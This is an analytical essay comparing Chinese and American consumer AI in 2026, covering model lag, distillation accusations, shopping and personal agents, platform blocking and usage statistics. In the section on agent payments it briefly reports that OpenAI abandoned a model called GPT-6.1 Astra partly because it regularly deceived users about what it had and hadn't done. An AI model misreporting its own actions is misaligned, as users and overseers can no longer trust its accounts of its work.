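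Lee's explanation begins with proof that something is possible, which he illustrated with the moon landing. Reasoning models fit this explanation well. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and kept its training methods secret, but DeepSeek's R1 surpassed o1-preview's ECI score 4.3 months later. By then OpenAI had released the full version of o1, which scored about three points higher than R1. Lee also suggested reverse engineering as a route but gave no example of it, and outsiders can rarely tell it apart from independent invention.

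Lee compares Chinese developers to a study group. One company publishes a model, and the others try it, perhaps ask how the company trained it, and then build and share their own. He told Olcott that the American labs, by contrast, each believe they are the genius who will solve AGI alone.

Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this. Between January and July 2026, the top-scoring Chinese company changed five times, among Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, while the top-scoring American company changed once, when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in June. Over the same period, the best Chinese score rose by 9.1 points and the best American score by 7.4.

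*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) also describes dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But Gul thinks these companies compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals, which makes "study group" sound too friendly. Competitors can learn from each other's published weights whether or not they want to cooperate.

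American companies can learn from those models too. Lee said they all studied DeepSeek's when it came out, and Cursor built a product on Kimi K2.5. Sharing probably helps the Chinese companies more, because they can learn more from one another than the American leaders can from weaker models.

The gap reopens when an American company finds something new. Lee attributes most breakthroughs to the United States, which has more of the top researchers and far more computing power. In the November interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, Lee said American companies have good reason to spend heavily on both, since researchers need computing power for experiments. Export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese companies to do the same. Fable 5.2's jump fits Lee's account, though a single jump is weak evidence for it.

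### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the most contested of Lee's mechanisms. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers, which scaling01 counts as distillation too.

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its reasoning model, and it later said it had taken steps to prevent this. Olcott said the accusation of theft seemed impossible to prove and asked Lee whether such measures were making it harder for Chinese companies to learn. Lee explained why OpenAI wanted to protect its work but did not say whether the measures worked.

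Since then Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation attempts to Chinese labs, according to scaling01. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The technology news site The Decoder reported the accusation and argued that Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity supports it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest leading models in cybersecurity.

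The inference is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers will learn little about subjects the other refuses to help with. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills. Three months later, according to 박, a DeepSeek model came second in a cybersecurity evaluation by Artificial Analysis, so not all Chinese developers shared the weakness.

scaling01 tried another approach, looking for a time when Chinese progress had sped up unnaturally. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones since some point between August and October 2025, even though they had less computing power. The blogger did not think this was good evidence of distillation. Following is easier than leading, the index covers skills that are easy to train for, and the comparison used the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

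Chinese labs have very likely used some distillation, but nobody outside them knows how much it contributed to their catching up. Distillation can't easily explain all of it, since Kimi K3 beat every American model at web design. If it were the main reason, blocking it should make the lag grow. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the current pressures on Chinese labs, but chip restrictions are another, so a longer lag in 2027 would not show which one caused it.

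### Are the models good enough?

Lee's consumer forecast depends more on his statement that "the models are good enough" than on how Chinese companies catch up. In December, according to 凤凰网, he said more specifically that DeepSeek had developed a model that covers 90 per cent of uses at about 5 to 10 per cent of Anthropic's cost. He did not explain how he counted the uses, and the other 10 per cent could include the ones people would pay most for.

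Few everyday requests need abilities that American models gained in the past eight months. Models from 2025 could easily translate a menu, explain a homework problem, summarise an article or draft a complaint to a landlord. In July, Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers (Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)).

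OpenAI's own products are further evidence. GPT-5.5 Instant, its fast model for everyday chat, scored 143.56 on the ECI in May 2026. The best American models had passed that score 13 months earlier, and the full GPT-5.5 scored 15 points higher. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had all released higher-scoring models in April. If GPT-5.5 Instant is good enough for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, a Chinese developer doesn't need to match the best American model to make a good chatbot.

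The general lag is a poor guide to image and video models. Gul describes ByteDance's video generator Seedance as one of the most capable systems of its kind. It alarmed Hollywood early in 2026, when a realistic clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise went viral.

The lag matters more for coding and other demanding work. Tools for this work have a small share of consumer AI users, but Andreessen Horowitz found that they attract a disproportionate share of the biggest American spenders. A hobbyist who wants an attractive web page may be happy with Kimi K3, but the PortBench results would have given somebody rebuilding a large program good reason to prefer GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

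Long agent tasks are the hardest case for Lee's forecast, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. Suppose that planning and booking a holiday takes 30 steps, and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the job 74 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, it will finish only 40 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone would notice the difference between 97 and 99 per cent in a chat with one question and one answer. The example exaggerates the problem, because real agents can correct some of their mistakes and an app can ask the user to confirm a payment.

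The lag can also be expressed as a difference in the length of task an agent can manage, measured by how long a person would need for it. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models complete half the time doubles about every four months. At that pace, a six-month lag means tasks about a third as long, and a twelve-month lag an eighth as long. If the best American agent could do eight hours of work, one that was a year behind could do one hour. That would still cover most personal errands, but few people would trust an agent with their money if it failed half the time. Consumer agents need to be much more reliable, and the tasks they can do that reliably are much shorter.

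The premise therefore holds for most chatbot use but is doubtful for agents that work alone for long periods. Even with agents, the lag hurts Chinese companies less at home than abroad. People in China have little access to ChatGPT or Claude, so if Doubao fails to book their holiday, they are more likely to try another Chinese app. Users in Brazil or Indonesia could switch to an American one.

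## Do Chinese internet companies build better AI applications?

If Chinese models are good enough for most everyday uses, the better products will come from whichever companies make the most of their models. Lee expected those to be the Chinese internet giants. The case he made to Olcott has four steps:

1. The Chinese giants compete harder than the American ones.
2. They develop models in order to have better applications, while the leading American labs are trying to reach AGI.
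3. American consumer apps have grown stale, and their owners are less willing to reinvent them.
4. Chinese companies will therefore produce most of the new consumer applications.

The last step depends on an assumption Lee did not state, that the owners of today's big apps will also make tomorrow's. That assumption leaves out OpenAI and the start-ups.

### Who competes harder

Alibaba's recent record is good evidence for the first step. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem* reports that Alibaba's original AI app, Tongyi, had far fewer users than ByteDance's Doubao. Alibaba relaunched the app as Qwen in November 2025 and set up a separate consumer division for it a month later. In 2026 it released major additions in January, May, June, August and September, and by October it was testing another.

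The large companies also compete for engineers. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reported that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's model unit, Seed, within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. One of them, Feng Jiashi, now runs Tencent's work on multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. The best-paid specialists earn 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. But the article also described more than 100 senior people leaving the large companies, some for start-ups or traditional industries. The Chinese AI industry is clearly competitive, but some of its most ambitious people no longer work for the companies on Lee's list.

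American companies were also building AI applications in 2026. OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots on 29 September to rival Meta's agent Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). At first, individuals needed a subscription costing at least $100 a month, but nine weeks later OpenAI added Dots to its $20 plan.

Lee could answer that American companies have only recently felt this pressure, while Chinese ones have faced it for years. He said in October 2025 that the Chinese companies had "mastered the art of figuring out product market fit", meaning that they know how to find out what large numbers of people want (VentureBeat). That may be true, but his forecast was about 2026, and by that autumn it was hard to see much difference in speed between the two groups.

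### Why they develop models

Lee told Olcott that Chinese companies would like to win the race to AGI but would not raise $500 billion and risk bankruptcy to do it. They want models that suit their products. Alibaba, for example, refined the model behind its shopping assistant on more than 20 years of its own sales data.

Alibaba is also an awkward example for Lee, because its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective. ByteDance has China's most popular chatbot. But its chief executive, Liang Rubo, said in September 2026 that the company would put more resources into the enterprise market now that agents were becoming practical, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*.

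A company can pursue AGI and still judge each model by how it helps the company's products, so Wu's statement doesn't refute Lee. Liang's statement is harder to dismiss, because Lee said in November that Chinese companies "just want to serve their investors" (Quiroz-Gutierrez), and a company with that aim will pursue profit even if that means turning away from consumers.

The contrast with America is also weaker than Lee suggested. OpenAI is trying to reach AGI, but it also runs the world's best-known AI app. When OpenAI launched Dots, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market version "for billions of people someday" (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026)).

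### Are American apps stale?

There is some historical support for Lee's point about reinvention, though whether Instagram is boring is a matter of taste. TikTok became the most downloaded app in the world, and Instagram and YouTube then added their own short-video feeds. VentureBeat also credited Chinese companies with AI features for live-stream shopping that Western companies later copied.

Meta's behaviour in 2026 counts against Lee. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spent part of September promoting Muse as a new app on a par with Instagram and WhatsApp. Lee gave the Chinese giants credit for building new apps as well as extending existing ones, so Meta should get the same credit, even if, as a defender of Lee might say, it was following start-ups and a new app does nothing for its old ones.

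Even if Lee is right about Instagram, his conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who is tired of Instagram can open ChatGPT, which is a gain for American consumer AI.

### What the companies launched

Alibaba did the most to connect an assistant to services people already use. On 15 January it linked its Qwen assistant to its shopping, payment, travel and map services, according to Alibaba (2026). A user could order food and pay through Alipay without leaving the chat, book a flight or hotel through the travel service Fliggy, or get guidance on renewing a passport. Wu Jia, an Alibaba vice president, demonstrated the assistant on stage by ordering 40 cups of bubble tea. An invitation-only trial feature could phone a restaurant and ask for a child's seat.

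The January version was much weaker at ordinary shopping. It covered only some types of product, offered three choices from Taobao, and sent the user there to pay (Caixin Global, 2026). On 11 May, Alibaba opened the whole catalogue of more than 4 billion products to Qwen and let users complete purchases in the chat (Alibaba, 2026). It also added a Qwen assistant to Taobao that can show how a garment would look on a photo of the user. Users can set a target price for an item, and the assistant orders it if the price falls that far within 30 days.

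Alibaba then brought in other companies, and by June Qwen users could deal with KFC, Luckin Coffee and several airlines through the app (Li, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines*). In August Alibaba added scheduled tasks and voice calls (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App*). It also let outside companies build agents that run inside Qwen. The courier SF Express built one that saves a customer's address and arranges a delivery from a one-sentence instruction (China Economic Review, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers*). In September Alibaba offered phone makers a package for adding such abilities to their handsets (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*).

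Qwen Go, which Alibaba was testing in October, deals with companies on the user's behalf. In one demonstration it looked through a user's flights, found a delay that qualified for compensation and telephoned to claim it. The call failed, so it switched to text-based customer service and negotiated 70 yuan, about $10, according to TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026). The user could watch each step and stop it.

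ByteDance has the more popular chatbot but was slower to release an agent of this kind. It upgraded the chatbot to Doubao 2.0 on 14 February and said the new model was suited to agents. It opened its personal agent, Xiaodou, to the public on 24 November, but only to people with an invitation code. ByteDance plans to move Xiaodou's features into Doubao gradually but gave no timetable, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026).

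Tencent may have the best position of the three, but it has made less visible use of it. It launched its chatbot, Yuanbao, in May 2024, and since April 2025 people have been able to add it as a contact on WeChat and message it there. WeChat already handles payments and hosts millions of "mini-programs", small apps that run inside it, so an agent there could reach a very large part of Chinese commerce. A March 2026 commentary in Digitimes, the Taiwanese newspaper that also published Li's article, described Tencent as quietly building such an agent.

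OpenAI's Dots are assistants that keep working after the user closes the app. A Dot can detect that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, with the user's approval, request a refund (OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses and have them help in live meetings, according to Keverenge (2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

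The technology journalist Casey Newton tried Dots and several competing American agents, and Dots impressed him most. His Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's document by finding his lease, researching city websites and checking his budget. This was one person's limited test, and the tasks had more to do with running a small business than with private life.

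Meta aims Muse more directly at consumers. It is free, and Zuckerberg plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, the kind of business model Lee associates with China. Google's assistant, Gemini, could carry out tasks across more than 40 popular apps by August (赵, in *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品*). A fifth of conversations in its live voice mode involved the phone's camera or a shared screen. A user could, for example, point the phone at a broken tap and ask what to do.

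Few people can compare all six, since Qwen's shopping services are for users in China, where OpenAI blocks access to its products. Qwen was probably the best of them for buying things during most of 2026, because it could complete more kinds of purchase from start to finish. Dots look stronger at personal administration that involves email, documents and many websites.

### Who was first

Chinese reports quickly claimed a first for Qwen. In *Alibaba’s Qwen App Launches AI Shopping With Full Ecosystem Integration*, Sun (2026) wrote in January that no company in the world had offered AI shopping and everyday services in this way before, and counted more than 400 functions. The claim is fair for the combination, but most of the individual features already existed. Start-ups or phone makers offered some of them earlier, which the table doesn't show because it compares only the six companies.

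| Feature | First of the six | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Telephoning a restaurant | Google, 2018 | Alibaba, January 2026 (by invitation) |
| Scheduled tasks in a chatbot | OpenAI, January 2025 | Alibaba, August 2026 |
| Paying inside a chatbot | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Alibaba, January 2026 |
| Buying when an item falls to a target price | Google, November 2025 | Alibaba, May 2026 |
| Operating other companies' phone apps | ByteDance, December 2025 | Google, 2026 |
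| Food, travel, shopping and payment in one assistant | Alibaba, January 2026 | None on the same scale |
| Personal agent that takes the initiative | Meta and OpenAI, September 2026 | Alibaba, October 2026 (trials); ByteDance, November 2026 (by invitation) |

The third row overstates OpenAI's progress. OpenAI launched "Instant Checkout" in autumn 2025 but soon gave up on it, and by March 2026 it had gone back to helping people find and compare products (Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026)). Alibaba had the first version that lasted. OpenAI returned to payments only on 13 November, ten months after Qwen's bubble tea orders. The fourth row slightly overstates Google's progress, because Google's version asks the user to confirm before it buys, and Taobao's does not.

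The scoring rule for Lee's forecast covers only features released since July 2025. If every later release were an imitation, three American features (chat payment, target prices and personal agents) and one Chinese feature (operating other apps) would count as copied. The United States would then win, because a lead of two is enough.

But a later release may not be an imitation. Alibaba introduced chat payment only three or four months after OpenAI, and Qwen Go was in trials two weeks after OpenAI announced Dots. Both projects had probably started before OpenAI made its versions public. If neither counts as a copy, the American lead shrinks or disappears, depending on how one counts ByteDance's agent, which opened two months after Dots. No way of counting these features puts China ahead, and this is the measure closest to what Lee predicted. A longer list that included video and photo apps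 might support his forecast better.

### One purchase, two routes

The Chinese companies' real advantage is easier to see in a single transaction. Suppose somebody wants an electric toothbrush safe for sensitive gums.

| Step | Qwen, on Taobao | A Dot, on independent websites |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Searches one catalogue and its customer reviews, and can consult the user's past orders | Opens several shops' websites and compares what it finds |
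| Sign in | Uses the customer's existing Alibaba account | Signs in to the chosen shop through a password manager |
| Approve | The user confirms the order in the chat | The user checks the item and the total, picks a card and passes a face or fingerprint check |
| Pay | Alibaba's payment system takes the money | OpenAI's wallet sends the shop a token, a code that stands in for the card number |
| Follow up | Qwen tracks the delivery and handles after-sales requests | The Dot deals with the shop's own delivery and returns service |

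Qwen has the easier job at every step because Alibaba knows how its listings are laid out, already has the customer's address and can see whether the payment went through. Qwen also doesn't have to prove to Taobao that the buyer is genuine.

This route fails when the best toothbrush is sold elsewhere. Pinduoduo or JD.com may sell the same one for less, but Alibaba has little reason to tell its customers so. Alibaba also earns money from the merchants on Taobao, so it has a stake in which products Qwen recommends. A Qwen user may see only a handful of products, and is less likely to notice that something is missing than a shopper looking through 50 listings. Misleading reviews can also distort Qwen's recommendations. Because the same company holds the conversations, purchase history and payment details, analysts cited by Yicai Global expect problems with privacy and data security.

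A Dot can in principle buy from any shop, but more can go wrong. It may misread an unfamiliar page and choose the wrong model, or a website may ask it to prove that it is human. Signing in became easier in December, when OpenAI connected Dots to its own password manager and to 1Password (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets the agent pay without seeing the card number, and the shop can take the payment through its existing system (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). At launch, it worked only in the United States, for people with an American Visa, Mastercard or American Express card.

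The payment itself can still fail. An automated buyer can look very much like a thief with a stolen card, so a shop's fraud filters may reject a purchase that the customer has approved, as Pogorelec (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. OpenAI has published guidance to help shops recognise legitimate agents, but each shop has to act on it.

Any agent can also misreport what it has done, which matters more when money is involved. OpenAI abandoned a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it introduced Dots, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots run on Astra's predecessor, which OpenAI considers much better behaved. Taobao customers can check an agent's account against the order history in the same app, while customers who buy through a Dot may have to look for the shop's confirmation email.

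### When a platform blocks the agent

Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers and service providers were banning agents from their platforms as OpenAI launched its wallet. A year earlier, Amazon had sued the American start-up Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Large retailers have good commercial reasons to object. Agents don't look at advertisements or buy on impulse, and customers who always shop through ChatGPT may stop caring which shop supplies the goods.

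China's best-known case involves two of the companies that Lee praised. In December 2025 ByteDance released a trial version of a Doubao assistant built into a ZTE phone. The assistant read the screen and tapped buttons as a person would, so it could use other companies' apps without those companies' cooperation. Within days, users who had let it operate Tencent's WeChat had trouble logging in. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat, then limited what it could do in financial apps and some games.

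WeChat's defenders had a reasonable argument, since software that can read a screen and press buttons can also read private messages and send money. But the result also suited Tencent, which would rather have its own agent in WeChat than ByteDance's.

Lee listed "monopolistic" among the Chinese giants' strengths, but this episode shows how monopoly hurts their customers. Qwen works smoothly on Taobao and Alipay because Alibaba controls them, while Tencent, which controls WeChat, keeps rivals' agents out of it. A person who shops on Taobao, orders lunch on Meituan and talks to friends on WeChat could end up with three assistants, each good at only some of these tasks. Most of the companies that joined Qwen are ones like KFC and SF Express, which gain customers from it and don't compete with Alibaba's main business.

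American agents face the same conflict, but with fewer dominant gatekeepers. If Amazon blocks a Dot, it can probably buy the toothbrush from the manufacturer's website or a pharmacy chain, and Visa and Mastercard have already agreed to process the payment. In China, people rely on a few apps for far more of daily life. The Chinese design was better in 2026 for anyone who stayed within one company's services, but the American design has more room to improve because every Dot becomes more useful when another shop admits agents.

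### What people in the industry thought

Others shared Lee's view. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports that technology executives and investors at the Hong Kong stock exchange's Future Tech Summit, held in Shenzhen on 11 June, said China was ahead in getting AI applications to everyday users. They also warned that Chinese AI companies were starting to look overvalued.

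Chi Zhang, who runs the finance industry business of Alibaba's cloud division, said that China was only "100 days behind" in models, a shorter lag than most published estimates. Zhang thought the country's greatest advantages and potential lay in applications, because of its many entrepreneurs and engineers and its stage of economic development. Lee had reached a similar conclusion by stressing the character of a few giants. Zhang's argument gives as much reason to expect good apps from start-ups as from those giants.

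Lixue Xia, the chief executive of Infinigence AI, which supplies computing power for AI, expected energy, infrastructure and open-source software to drive China's growth on the way to AGI. This is hard to reconcile with Lee's description of an industry that cares more about products than about AGI.

The summit is modest evidence for a Chinese lead. Zhang works for a company that Lee's forecast favours, and that company also owns the South China Morning Post, which published Shen's article. A company can also get its apps to users without making better ones.

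Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University who studies technology, disagreed with Lee's general outlook in early 2025, saying that the United States was dominating both in research and "from a product point of view" (The Wire China (2025)). Alibaba had not yet launched Qwen as a consumer app, so his judgement is weak evidence about 2026. The same article shows that Lee had been early before, when he predicted in January 2025 that 2025 would be "the year of AI apps".

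Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in June 2026 that ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code would not be the only super-apps, because new opportunities would "inevitably emerge" (Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). Yao was defending Tencent against the charge that it had fallen behind, but the two products treated as the ones to beat were both American.

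Some young Chinese users have made the same judgement. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes a party near Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, where about ten people in their twenties gathered to learn how to build websites and apps with AI. The host taught them to use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starting with how to get around OpenAI's block on users in China. The guests are not typical consumers, and coding is the area where the model lag matters most, but they could have used Chinese tools without getting around a block.

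### The Spring Festival giveaways

Some of the Chinese apps' success in 2026 came from giveaways. In February, before the Lunar New Year on the 17th, Alibaba handed out coupons for food and drink ordered through Qwen. The number of active users rose sevenfold despite some technical problems, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

That figure almost certainly refers to daily users. Qwen already had more than 100 million monthly users in January, and seven times as many would be half the population of China. A giveaway also inflates daily counts the most, because it brings people in on the same few days. Doubao had a holiday peak too, passing 100 million daily users over the New Year, according to The Standard's *ByteDance Zhipu AI and Alibaba named to TIMEs top 10*, which cited TIME magazine.

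A peak in daily users is a poor guide to how many will stay, as a hypothetical example shows. An app has 10 million daily users, and a coupon brings the total to 70 million. If one in ten of the newcomers stays after the coupons run out, the app keeps 6 million of them and has 16 million daily users. That is a substantial gain of 60 per cent, but far less than the seven-fold rise at the peak. Judging the quality of the product would require knowing how many people ordered a second drink at full price.

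The later evidence on Qwen is mixed. In September, QuestMobile found that Doubao's users opened their app most often and DeepSeek's users spent the most time in theirs, so Qwen led on neither measure. DeepSeek led on time spent even though it has no shop or payment system to reward people for coming back.

Subsidies can change habits permanently, as Tencent's history shows. In 2014 it let WeChat users send each other small gifts of money for the Spring Festival, which encouraged them to link their bank cards to the app. Many then used WeChat to pay for other things. Alibaba's coupons could work the same way, because a customer who has ordered tea through Qwen knows how to do it and has already authorised the payment. The coupons also gave Alibaba a large test of its ordering system, which had technical problems.

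American companies subsidise their agents as well, though less visibly. Meta charges nothing for Muse. Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI had limited the launch of Dots partly because they need so much computing power, but nine weeks later OpenAI gave Dots to its $20 subscribers at no extra cost (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI attributed this to efficiency gains. Giving away an agent is still a better test of the product than giving away drinks to attract users, because people who sign up for a free agent at least want the agent.

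In November, during the Singles' Day shopping festival, a live-stream host sold 100,000 monthly memberships of QwenWork, Alibaba's productivity service, in half an hour at 0.01 yuan each (Xinhua's *Singles' Day delivers AI services into Chinese shopping carts* (2026)). Each membership came with about 20 million tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use. One buyer, an office worker named Zhang Ji, had been using Qwen to prepare documents since May. She had also planned a family trip to Singapore with it and tried Doubao and DeepSeek. She bought the membership because it cost almost nothing. Her purchase counts as a new subscription for Alibaba, but her earlier months of regular, unprompted use are much better evidence that she likes the product.

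## How many people use the apps, and how much

ChatGPT has almost three times as many users as Doubao, the most popular Chinese assistant. OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Doubao had 419 million monthly users that month, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026), a summary of QuestMobile's autumn report. Comparing ChatGPT's weekly count with Doubao's monthly one can only understate ChatGPT's lead, because anyone who uses an app in a given week also counts as a monthly user.

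### The latest counts

| Assistant | Users | Period | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Week | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | Month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Gemini | Over 1 billion | Month | August 2026 | Google |
| Gemini | 662 million | Month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Month | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | 245 million | Month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
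| Doubao | 419 million | Month | September 2026 | QuestMobile |
| Qwen | 167 million | Month | First half of 2026 | QuestMobile |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | Month | First half of 2026 | QuestMobile |

The companies' own counts call for some caution. OpenAI's "collective 1.2B weekly users" may include people who use its other products but not ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) pointed out that Google didn't explain what it counts as an active user when it announced Gemini's billion monthly users. Google also puts Gemini into Android, Chrome, Search and Workspace, so many people have it without choosing it. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million users at about the time Google was claiming 900 million.

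Meta has not published a user total for Meta AI since May 2025. Sensor Tower found that the assistant's monthly users rose by 973 per cent in a year, compared with 62 per cent for ChatGPT, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Such a large percentage usually means that the starting number was small.

OpenAI says ChatGPT reached one billion weekly users in August, though some accounts say July. According to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, the company was still "about to reach" that number on 30 July and had aimed to pass it by the end of 2025.

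Doubao had 382 million users in QuestMobile's first-half ranking, and adding Qwen's and DeepSeek's users brings the sum to 679 million. All of China's AI-native apps together had only 499 million monthly users in May, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026), so many people must use more than one. Doubao ranked 16th among all Chinese apps, with a third as many users as WeChat, which had 1.154 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). QuestMobile counts only people in China, which matters little for Doubao but leaves out DeepSeek's users abroad.

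The United States clearly leads on total users, and no plausible error in these panels would close the gap. Under the scoring rule's 25 per cent margin, Doubao would have needed 880 million users in May to draw with ChatGPT. QuestMobile's estimate for Doubao was less than half of that, and Xsignal's higher estimate, for June, was only a little more than half.

### Share of the home population

The two countries are much closer on the share of their own people who use AI, and the sources disagree about which is ahead.

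| Source | Whom it covers | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's official count | Whole population, use in the past six months | December 2025 | 42.8% | – |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | Working-age adults | November 2025 | – | 54.6% |
| Pew Research Center | Adults who ever use chatbots | February 2026 | – | 49% |
| Japanese government survey | Respondents who have used generative AI | Published July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.6% |
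| Microsoft | People aged 15 to 64 | Published November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Estimates for the United States alone range from 26 to 76 per cent. That range is far wider than the gap between the countries in any one source, so taking each country's figure from a different source can produce almost any result.

CNNIC, the state body that keeps China's internet statistics, counted 602 million AI users in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. China Innovation Watch compared CNNIC's adoption rate of 42.8 per cent with the St. Louis Fed's 54.6 per cent for the United States and concluded that China was behind. Fortune (2026) described ordinary people using AI to book travel, order food and hail rides.

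The Chinese and American shares aren't directly comparable, because CNNIC divides by the whole population, including small children and the very old, while the American survey covers only working-age adults. China has roughly 960 million people aged 15 to 64. If every Chinese user were in that age group, about 63 per cent of the group would be users. Some users are schoolchildren or pensioners, so the true share is lower, but it could easily equal the American one.

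Pew's estimate is lower than the Fed's partly because it includes retired people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that use had risen from 33 per cent in 2024, though Pew changed its question in between. Another American figure, 57 per cent, comes from a Census Bureau survey in June 2025, as USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) explains. The survey asked whether anybody in the household had used AI in the past two months, so one person's use could count for a whole family.

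#### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft's data are the most favourable to the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites the November 2025 figures in the table. By the second quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people using AI in the United States had reached 33.0 per cent, 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). China wasn't among the top 25 economies in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), so its share was below that of Italy, which ranked 25th with 30.2 per cent.

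Microsoft estimates use from data its own products collect, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. This method doesn't rely on people's memory, but it gives much lower results than surveys. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft put American use at 28.3 per cent, about half the Fed's estimate for November. Economics Observatory also noted this gap.

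The method is probably least reliable for China. Microsoft can observe Windows computers, but Doubao and Qwen are mainly phone apps, so Microsoft has to infer most of their use from the adjustments. A Chinese share of 15 per cent would be about 150 million people, fewer than half the number who used Doubao alone in the first half of 2026.

#### The surveys that favour China

The Japanese figures come from a white paper by Japan's communications ministry, which surveyed people in four countries. The 93.6 per cent figure for China cannot describe the whole population, since it would be more than twice the official count. The survey almost certainly reached people who were already online and fairly keen on AI. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) also reported that 89 per cent of online adults in China had used AI tools in the past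 year. That figure excludes people who are offline, and people who answer online surveys are more likely than most to try new software.

The white paper is still useful because respondents in both countries answered the same questions. China's figure of 93.6 per cent is 24 per cent higher than the American figure of 75.6 per cent, a gap just small enough to count as a draw.

Its results on frequency are easy to misread. 凤凰网 reported that 47.9 per cent of Americans but only 42.5 per cent of Chinese respondents used generative AI almost every day. 愛傳媒's *日官方白皮書揭AI普及差距 陸生成式AI使用率93.6%居冠、日本仍落後* (2026) took this to mean that the United States had the most heavy daily use. But in Japan about 65 per cent said they used it at least weekly, and only 58.8 per cent had ever used it at all. Those figures make sense only if the frequency question went to users alone. To get shares of everyone surveyed,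 each has to be multiplied by the share who use AI:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Have used generative AI | 93.6% | 75.6% |
| Users who do so almost daily | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| Everyone surveyed who does so almost daily | 39.8% | 36.2% |
| Users who do so at least weekly | Nearly 90% | About 76% |
| Everyone surveyed who does so at least weekly | About 84% | About 57% |

On this reading, China is slightly ahead even on daily use and far ahead on weekly use, at least among the kind of people who answer such surveys.

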